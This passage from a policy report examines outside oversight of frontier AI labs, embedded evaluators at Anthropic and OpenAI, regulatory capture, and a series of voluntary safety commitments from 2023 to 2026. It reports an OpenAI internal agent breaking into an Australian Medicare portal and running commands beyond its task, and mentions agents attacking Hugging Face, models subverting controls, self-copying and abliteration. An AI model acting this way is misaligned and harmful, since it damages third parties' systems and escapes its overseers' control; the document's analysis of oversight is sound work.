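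In its answers to a questionnaire, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had worked with both institutes and with private evaluators. It gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model, which are copies saved partway through development, as well as the final candidates for launch. Testing an early checkpoint leaves time to act on a bad result, but the finished model may behave differently. A launch candidate is nearly the finished model, but it tends to arrive when the company has already planned the release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests on early checkpoints since GPT-4.

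In these tests, institutes usually give a model questions and tasks. They don't routinely get its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its training data or records of how the company's staff use it. They can therefore measure dangerous skills fairly well, such as finding security holes in software, but they see little of how a model acts inside the lab. This gap matters much more once companies run thousands of agents internally.

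Labs also grant this access voluntarily. A lab that dislikes an institute's findings can be slower to cooperate next time, so an institute with no legal right to a model has a reason to avoid offending the lab. Darren Jones suspects that Britain stayed off the Call for Control to protect its institute's special access to American models, which would be a similar problem in foreign policy.

### The labs invite evaluators in

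In 2026 the labs began proposing how outsiders should monitor them. The proposals came during a wider debate about the speed of AI development, which an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" also addressed. In September, after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced fears about existential threats, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for slower development of advanced models.

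Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lab has slowed down, so Amodei's plan called for every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded third-party evaluators (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company was following its own safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei called this the key step for making any commitment on pace verifiable. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for other companies, and on 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

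Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges objected that METR, the non-profit Amodei had named as an example, couldn't do a supervisor's job because it had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. He also doubted its independence, quoting METR's admission that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He was right about authority, but his claim that the plan looked like an attempt to evade oversight seems too harsh for a company that was volunteering for more scrutiny than any law demanded. It also matters to governments that METR, unlike a bank supervisor, doesn't report to the state, so officials can only read what it publishes for everybody.

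Anthropic moved first, naming the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab while doing other significant business with it. Anthropic also said it would pay Accenture directly for the work.

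The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is closer to what Amodei described. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR can also tell readers what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

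METR's position is unusual even at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* described three levels of access, with only METR at the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, was at the lowest, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

The process started badly at OpenAI. In October the company fired three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni said that former colleagues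 were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the firings, employees who are afraid to speak are of little help to evaluators.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. They will look at whether models try to subvert the company's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice.
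- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and intends to assess the company's monitoring systems as well.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for traits such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

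These groups are serious, but their terms of access fall short of what Altman pledged. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI had to approve each member of Transluce's team. It also decides on any request for further access and can redact non-public information from the report. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about it. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and governments have no right to see that committee's work.

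Apollo's team can talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it may suggest names. If other employees approach Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it some other way. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that, in return, OpenAI agreed not to hide information merely because it was unflattering. Apollo can also explain publicly what it was unable to check. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the deal.

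Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal staff messages on Slack. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that the pilots were happening, and with credible partners, but insisted that they didn't meet Altman's commitment. That judgment seems fair. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether OpenAI intends to meet that commitment.

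### The Medicare breach

The day after the Evian lunch, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked an internal model, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public products, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics body. It then found a way to run commands, without an account or password, on the server of a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

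It took 93 days for this news to reach the prime minister's office, and the delay had three stages:

1. For 55 days, from 18 June to 12 August, OpenAI had no record of the breach. Its security team had documented it by the latter date, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" prompted by the Hugging Face attack.
2. For another 29 days OpenAI knew and Australia didn't. The company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.
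3. For the last nine days the information was inside the government but hadn't reached the top. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the security hole on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September.

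Consultation didn't help. Richard Marles, then the acting prime minister, met Altman in September and later said that Altman hadn't mentioned the breach, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Altman may not have known about it. Either way, a government that relies on meetings learns only what the executive knows and chooses to mention. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, finally raised the breach with Altman on 23 September, the day of the Security Council briefing, and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long".

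A government institute with the usual access would probably have missed the breach too. Institutes test models that a company is preparing to release, whereas the evidence here was in the logs of an internal exercise. An embedded evaluator who could read OpenAI's monitoring records would have had a better chance, and reporting incidents was part of the role that Amodei proposed. But OpenAI's own staff had full access to those logs and took eight weeks to find the breach, so a visiting team of six would probably not have found it much faster.

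A duty to report would have helped most during the 29 days when OpenAI knew about a security hole in an Australian government server and said nothing. If the law had required a first notice within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have heard by about 15 August. Instead, the server's owner remained unaware of the hole for the rest of the 29 days. OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

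The duty would need careful drafting, though, to settle when the reporting deadline starts and which incidents count. If the deadline runs only from the end of the company's investigation, the company could delay its report by prolonging the investigation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk. An agent that reads file names on a statistics portal probably falls outside it. A Californian report also goes to the state's emergency services office, so it would not alert the Australian government.

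OpenAI's voluntary system has a different weakness. Six days after the email to Services Australia, the company published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six reports. The Australian case wasn't among them because incidents that affected a third party went on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Delaying publication makes sense while a security hole is still open, because criminals could exploit it, but that doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the victim, who is the only one able to close it.

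Australia was partly at fault. A reporting rule has to specify a recipient who will read the message at once and know whom to call. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said incident reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had not met those requirements. His government planned to introduce a law on AI safety standards before the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

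A 72-hour deadline and a proper point of contact could have saved Australia about a third of the 93 days. Dialogue could not have shortened most of the remaining time, because neither OpenAI nor Australia yet knew what OpenAI's agent had done.

### Regulatory capture

When a government depends on companies for its knowledge, they can more easily shape the rules to their own advantage, which is known as regulatory capture. Officials who hear mostly from labs may come to see the problem as the labs do, even if no one takes a bribe or acts in bad faith. The labs also choose which facts to share.

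On 20 June 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act, citing documents it had obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests. In a paper it sent in September 2022, OpenAI had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high-risk", a category that carries heavy legal duties. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't put them in that category. By then Altman was touring the world calling for AI regulation, and nine days after TIME's report, OpenAI published its account of what policymakers wanted.

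OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked for its views, that it had commented on the draft at the time, and that it supported the goal of safe AI. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. Companies are entitled to comment on bills, other technology firms had lobbied for similar changes, and the documents don't prove that OpenAI's paper caused this change. Altman could also want light duties for GPT-3 and a strict licence for something far more powerful without contradicting himself, though that combination would also have spared OpenAI's existing products from the stricter rules. Gizmodo noted that a post on regulation by OpenAI's leaders gave the risks of existing AI a single sentence.

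The worry has grown since the labs started designing their own oversight. Formosa Deportiva reported that critics compared the arrangement to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought the underlying problem was money, because somebody has to pay the evaluators and the labs have the most money and the most interest in the result.

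Evaluators and labs have tried to protect evaluators' independence in several ways. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing costs, equipment and a workspace. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which should make it less dependent on any one lab's goodwill. Anthropic accepts that its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on "cool off periods". The right to disclose what a lab refused to show them may be evaluators' most useful protection, because it makes each refusal a little embarrassing for the lab.

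None of this gives an evaluator or a government the power to compel labs to cooperate. The obvious remedy, which several participants suggested at Bletchley, is to put the voluntary commitments into law. An institute with a statutory right to test models wouldn't need to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. Labs could still lobby over the statute's wording, so governments would also need to publish what the companies asked them for. Outsiders know about OpenAI's 2022 paper because the Commission had to release it, and about the Medicare emails because an Australian senator, Fatima Payman, requested them.

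## What the labs have promised

Before a government can turn the labs' voluntary commitments into law, it has to work out what they committed to. This is difficult because, although the leading labs have agreed to several joint texts on AI safety since 2023, some of the promises in them are so vague that a company couldn't break them.

Five questions help to sort the useful promises from the rest:

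1. Who promises? People can hold a named company to its word, but not "the AI community".
2. What act does the company promise? Publishing a report is an act, while taking a risk seriously is only an attitude.
3. What triggers the act? It could be a date, the release of a model or a worrying test result.
4. Who checks? The company may check itself, hire somebody or let a government in.
5. What follows a breach? It could be anything from bad press to a fine or a ban on selling the model.

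None of the joint texts contains a promise that answers all five questions. A lab would make such a promise if, for example, it agreed to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, to show the results to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, and to keep the model off the market for six months if the lab skips the test.

### A principle that nobody can break

The ten Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are an example of a text that isn't a commitment. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September to consider whether they could agree on principles. The Ditchley Foundation, which hosts policy discussions, then ran confidential talks and published the principles on 4 December, according to its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Under the principles, people must stay in charge of AI at all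 times, and developers must build safety, honesty and transparency into it from the start, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

The National quoted the principle that sounds most like a commitment: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." If a bank uses a lab's model to screen loan applications and the model wrongly rejects thousands of people, the lab and the bank share responsibility under this principle. But the quoted sentence doesn't specify what their shares should be proportionate to or who decides, so a lab that paid nothing could reply that its share was zero. If the lab had instead promised to pay half of any compensation that a court awards to the applicants, everyone would know whether it had kept its promise.

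It isn't clear which labs have committed to the principles. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse cited a BBC report that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement refers to participants from such companies who contributed to the principles, but doesn't mention signatures. LaCasse added that it was unclear whether the principles are binding.

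The principles still have some value, though they are not yet commitments. The foundation described them modestly, as a way to frame human values and limits that people might use to judge their choices. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, thought engineers now had to put them into practice, which would mean being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

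### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, three weeks after OpenAI published its account of what governments wanted, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, including IBM and Nvidia, and Apple followed in July 2024. According to the full list, which OpenAI republished, the companies agreed to:

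1. "red-team" their models, which means having people inside and outside the company attack them to find dangerous flaws;
2. work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. develop watermarks or other ways for people to tell that sound or images came from an AI system;
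6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they performed in safety tests;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build frontier systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The sixth item, on public reports, is the best of these because it applies whenever a company releases a significant new model, and anyone can check whether a report has appeared. The promise to prioritise research is much weaker, because a company could claim to have kept it by employing a few researchers. The last item covers work the companies already hoped to sell.

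The red-teaming commitment was surprisingly detailed for 2023. The companies agreed to give significant attention to whether a model could copy itself, control physical systems, find and exploit security holes, or lower the barriers to making biological, chemical or radiological weapons.

The commitments were narrow, though. Where they mentioned particular models, they covered only generative models more powerful overall than those already released, which included GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The companies therefore didn't have to red-team or report on models they were already selling. Both duties also applied only to public releases, so they didn't cover models that a lab used only internally. This exclusion probably seemed like a technicality in 2023, but it became a major gap in the summer of 2026 because the model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal one.

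The companies didn't name anyone to check their compliance or set any penalty for a breach. They intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, presented the commitments as a contribution to policymakers' ongoing discussion of new laws.

The White House also announced that it had consulted 20 other governments on the commitments: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. China wasn't on the list. The announcement supports OpenAI's claim of wide official interest better than OpenAI's own post does, because it comes from a government and names countries. But being willing to discuss a list of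 promises shows only limited interest, and the White House didn't report how any of the 20 replied.

### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7 governments published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The code came out of the Hiroshima process, a series of talks they had begun under Japan's presidency.

Most of the G7 code's 11 actions resemble those on the White House list. Developers should test for risks, publish what their systems can and can't do, secure their model weights, label AI-generated content, and research ways to reduce harm. The G7 added several actions that the American list lacked or only touched on. Developers should look for incidents and patterns of misuse after releasing a system, publish their risk management policies, help develop international technical standards, and protect personal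 data and intellectual property in their training data.

Governments wrote the code for companies, which hadn't agreed to follow it, so a company could ignore it completely without breaking a promise. The actions in the code apply throughout a system's life, and most of them depend on what is "appropriate".

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy, introduced a standard questionnaire to track who was following the code. Companies could answer questions on topics such as how they identify risks, handle incidents and label content, and the OECD would publish their answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round that spring, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

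A company that answers at least puts a description of its own conduct on the record, in a format that lets readers compare it with its rivals. But the OECD doesn't audit the answers, so it treats a company that only claims to have a strong process for responding to incidents the same as one that has such a process.

### The promise to stop, made at Seoul

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea held a summit in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral of France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. Four more joined later: Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China.

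The companies first repeated most of the White House list as good practice. Then they promised something new. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025, and the framework would set out:

- thresholds at which the severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless the company reduced them;
- how the company would assess whether a model was close to a threshold, including before and during training where appropriate;
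- what the company would do to keep risks below the threshold, and what it would do if a model reached it.

Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds. This is the strongest commitment in any of the joint texts. It specifies an action, the condition that triggers it, and a deadline for writing the rules down.

But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. A company that doesn't want to stop can set them high, or conclude that its safeguards are good enough. The signatories agreed to seek input on the thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments, but only as appropriate. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics were involved in assessing risk, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

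The Seoul text is also the only one of these collective commitments with Chinese signatories. In December 2024, another 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made their own safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. These included commitments on red-teaming, data security and transparency, which suggests that Chinese and Western companies are willing to make similar promises, though usually in separate documents.

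### New Delhi's two commitments

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, a group of foreign labs and Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen made two voluntary commitments. They agreed to publish or share anonymous statistics on how people use AI, to help governments make better policy on jobs and skills. They also agreed to strengthen tests of how well their models work in more languages and cultures, particularly in developing countries.

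Neither commitment is about catastrophic risk. The one on languages is somewhat relevant to safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in a language its developers tested less. But the companies set no date or minimum number of languages, and gave no way for anyone to check their progress. India had organised its summit around spreading AI's benefits, and the commitments reflect that focus.

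### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, President Trump and six AI company leaders signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard reported that Trump issued an executive order the same day telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows.

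Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* named six signatories alongside Trump: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both been at the White House in 2023, were not on the list.

Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also make sure its models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
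2. An internal oversight team. It checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator. It makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board. It oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The wording on hacking is clearly better than in 2023. It covers training, so it would have applied to an agent that broke into a server before the model's release. It is also unusually easy to test, because outsiders can sometimes detect a break-in. If anything, the companies promised too much. They undertook to "ensure" a result that none of them had managed to guarantee that summer, rather than to take a step within their control, such as installing monitoring software.

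As Business Standard pointed out, the signatories didn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Each company therefore picks its own auditor, and auditors could apply quite different standards. The reports go to the board committee, and the four layers don't require companies to publish them or send them to a government. The public may therefore not get to read the audits, although the signatories wrote that the controls and audits would give the public confidence.

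Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That slightly understates the role of the external auditor, who could embarrass a company's management in front of its board. But it describes the government's role accurately, because Trump signed as a witness to the companies' promises and took on no duty to inspect anything. He called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time, and agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices.

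The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX representing its subsidiary xAI, and the White House announced a timetable. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

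Dates make a promise of this kind much easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors are due a month before the companies have to finish their minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. The standards are also internal, so each company can decide how demanding its minimum is. LaCasse, following a report by Semafor, described the deadlines as binding, but wrote that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses them.

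### The Paris Call of November 2026

#### Who signed

Accounts of who signed the Paris Call on 9 November differ. The Prime Minister of Canada lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan among the first endorsers.

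The list of six is more likely to be right. *Macron pide prohibir "ciertos usos" de la IA* (ABC Color, 2026) and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) give the same six names. Another ABC Color report, based on a statement from the French presidency, lists the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone as participants in the meeting, so the Dutch government may have copied a list of participants. The Call is open to new endorsements, and any of the three countries could still sign.

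Ten companies signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Sakana is missing from the Dutch list. Several of the companies are not leading labs, such as Synthesia, which makes AI-generated video. Four research and civil society groups also signed, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation.

Bessent, representing the United States, and representatives of the UN and the OECD took part but didn't sign. China, Google and Meta didn't sign either. Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so they don't object to signing safety promises in general.

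The French presidency claimed that the Call was the first declaration to bring together company commitments for a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models. This gives France too much credit, since 16 companies had already signed safety commitments in Seoul.

#### Evaluation

Governments, researchers and developers agreed to build a common evaluation framework. It will focus on misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from models that act more independently or against their developers' intentions, including loss of control. Published findings will go into a public repository, which could include the results and methods of stress tests. The three groups also want to use an existing international network of government testing bodies to make results easier to compare.

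A shared format would be useful because each lab currently reports its tests in its own way. When results differ, readers can't easily tell whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's or whether the companies just ran different tests.

Developers committed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, but they will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and even then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outside evaluators very little access today could continue to do so and argue that it had kept this promise. All the signatories also committed to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, along with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". This commitment is much firmer, but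 it depends on the authorities having standards.

#### Incident reporting

The third strategic commitment in the Call is to information sharing, reporting and early warning. It covers serious cyber incidents, incidents in which a developer loses control of an AI system, and other warning signs of serious harm. The information could pass between companies, between governments, or from a company to a government.

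The Call's details are weaker than its headline. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements so that they classify incidents the same way and share information in time. They will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover. They didn't set a deadline for reporting an incident or say who should receive the report. OpenAI was slow to email Services Australia and sent the email to a public inbox, but it's hard to find a sentence in the Call that this would have broken.

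Governments made a fairly concrete promise to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others with reasonable grounds can report systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. Some researchers at OpenAI presumably want such a channel after the firings there in October. Developers only recognised the importance of internal reporting lines that protect their researchers.

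#### Shutdown

Developers committed to building fail-safe mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". The companies had made no similar commitment in 2023.

The promise requires a company to have a switch but doesn't specify when the company must use it. It also covers only operations within the developer's control. That limit is necessary, since Mistral can't switch off a copy of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) running on a stranger's computer. But it also excludes the most frightening case, in which an agent has copied itself onto servers its developer can't find and the fail-safe might not reach it.

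The developers acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique for altering an open-weight model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They agreed it was important to address the problem while preserving the benefits of open models, but didn't commit to any particular measure.

#### No shared limits on risk

CeSIA, a French AI safety group that has campaigned for international "red lines" on AI, criticized the Call as too weak. Stanciuc, who reported the criticism, noted that the text sets no shared risk limits, meaning agreed levels of danger above which no signatory may release or keep running a model.

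The Paris framework gives labs a common way to measure danger, which is probably a precondition for a common limit, but it doesn't set that limit. Two labs could run the same test, find that their models give an amateur the same amount of help with a biological weapon, and publish the results in the same format and repository. If one lab then cancelled its model and the other released its own, both would have honoured the Call.

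The six governments that signed the Call could set six different limits on how dangerous a model may be, or none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based in a country that didn't sign. This weakens the otherwise reasonable defense that a defender of the Call could offer, which is that governments should set the limits and the companies have already promised to comply strictly if a national authority bans models above a certain level of danger.

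Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News he thought the declaration would never work without regulators to follow up, because voluntary standards hadn't worked before. He had no objection to its content.

France and Canada published different wordings of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). In the Élysée's version, participants agree on the urgency of results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. Canada's version of the same sentence omits "verification". The omission may be a drafting slip, and it doesn't change the companies' duties, because the word appears in a description of the day's discussions. Neither version explains how a government would verify what a lab does inside its own data centres.

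Macron announced a more specific promise in an interview about protecting children, published around the same time. According to ABC Color, he said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would commit to independent evaluations and audits before offering their models to minors. The Paris Call has no equivalent commitment to audit frontier models before companies release them to everyone else.

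### The texts side by side

The table does not list penalties for breaking the commitments, because the signatories specified none.

| Text | Who promised | Main acts | Trigger | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Red-team models, protect weights, publish reports | Mostly the public release of a model stronger than those of mid-2023 | Nobody named, though anyone can read the reports |
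| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Companies that choose to follow it | 11 actions, including testing, incident monitoring and data protection | None; applies throughout a system's life | The OECD publishes companies' own answers |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework; don't develop or deploy a model whose risks stay too high | A threshold that each company sets | The company, with outside input "as appropriate" |
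| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | Foreign and Indian developers | Share usage statistics, test in more languages | None | Nobody named |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 companies, with Trump | Internal controls, oversight team, external auditor, board committee | Dates in December 2026 and January 2027, then continuous | An auditor that the company hires, and its board |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 companies and 6 states | Common evaluation framework, incident sharing, shutdown mechanisms | None for most pledges; national standards where they exist | National authorities and independent evaluators, with wide exceptions |

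### What became more specific

The 2026 promises cover more of the companies' internal work than the 2023 ones did. The first White House commitments dealt mainly with public release, whereas the Accord and the Paris Call both cover training, and the shutdown pledge explicitly covers internal use. The promises also shifted from general areas of concern to particular events. The companies promised in 2023 to test whether a model could help with hacking, whereas in 2026 they promised that their models wouldn't accidentally hack anyone. The events of summer 2026 probably explain most of this change, since it's hard to keep a promise vague just after a widely reported incident that it should have prevented.

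The companies also became more specific about who does the work. A lab that signed the Accord needs a team, an auditor and a board committee, and journalists can ask for the names of the people involved.

The newer agreements are weaker on limits. Neither the Accord nor the Paris Call repeats the May 2024 Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks remain too high. That promise hasn't lapsed, since the Paris signatories cited the Seoul commitments as groundwork for their own. But the companies had two chances to restate their strongest promise in the autumn of 2026, first in front of a president and then in front of several heads of government, and they promised better monitoring instead. A company with excellent controls, an honest auditor and an attentive board can still release a model that its competitors would consider too dangerous.

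The signatories have also become more fragmented. American, European, Arab, Korean and Chinese companies all signed in Seoul. In 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the American text from the autumn and the French text. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the American text, Microsoft and Mistral signed only the French one, and no Chinese company signed either.

The six texts also don't require anyone to report a serious incident to a particular official within a set time. Even if all of them had been in force in June 2026, OpenAI would have had no deadline for telling Australia about the hole in the country's Medicare portal.

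## Whether the promises are kept

A government that wants safeguards soon has good reason to accept a voluntary promise. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but its duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025. The seven companies that made commitments at the White House in July 2023 promised to start immediately. On 26 October, OpenAI (2023) published a progress update for the Bletchley summit. By then, it had released a new image generator, DALL-E 3, after testing whether the model would draw diagrams useful to someone making a chemical or nuclear weapon. It had also published a system card, a report on the model's risks and test results.

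Companies also tend to know more than officials about which safeguards work, and a voluntary scheme lets them try different ones. Legislators can then copy whatever succeeds, as they have at least once. Anthropic wrote its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require such frameworks from frontier developers, as Anthropic (2026) noted in a review of its own record.

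The first argument against voluntary promises is financial. A lab that holds back a model for six months to build safeguards loses sales to its rivals. If a careless rival then causes a disaster, the public will probably blame the whole industry, including the careful lab. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, described the same problem among polluting firms. The whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each firm has a reason to leave the effort to others, which economists call free riding. A lab that leaves safety to others may not have to break its promise, because labs can often rewrite their own commitments.

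If the critics are right, companies are likely to comply least where compliance is burdensome and hard for outsiders to see, and to weaken their promises as keeping them becomes more burdensome.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of the 2023 commitments. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting disloyal staff. Each of the 16 signatories got a point for every indicator that its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

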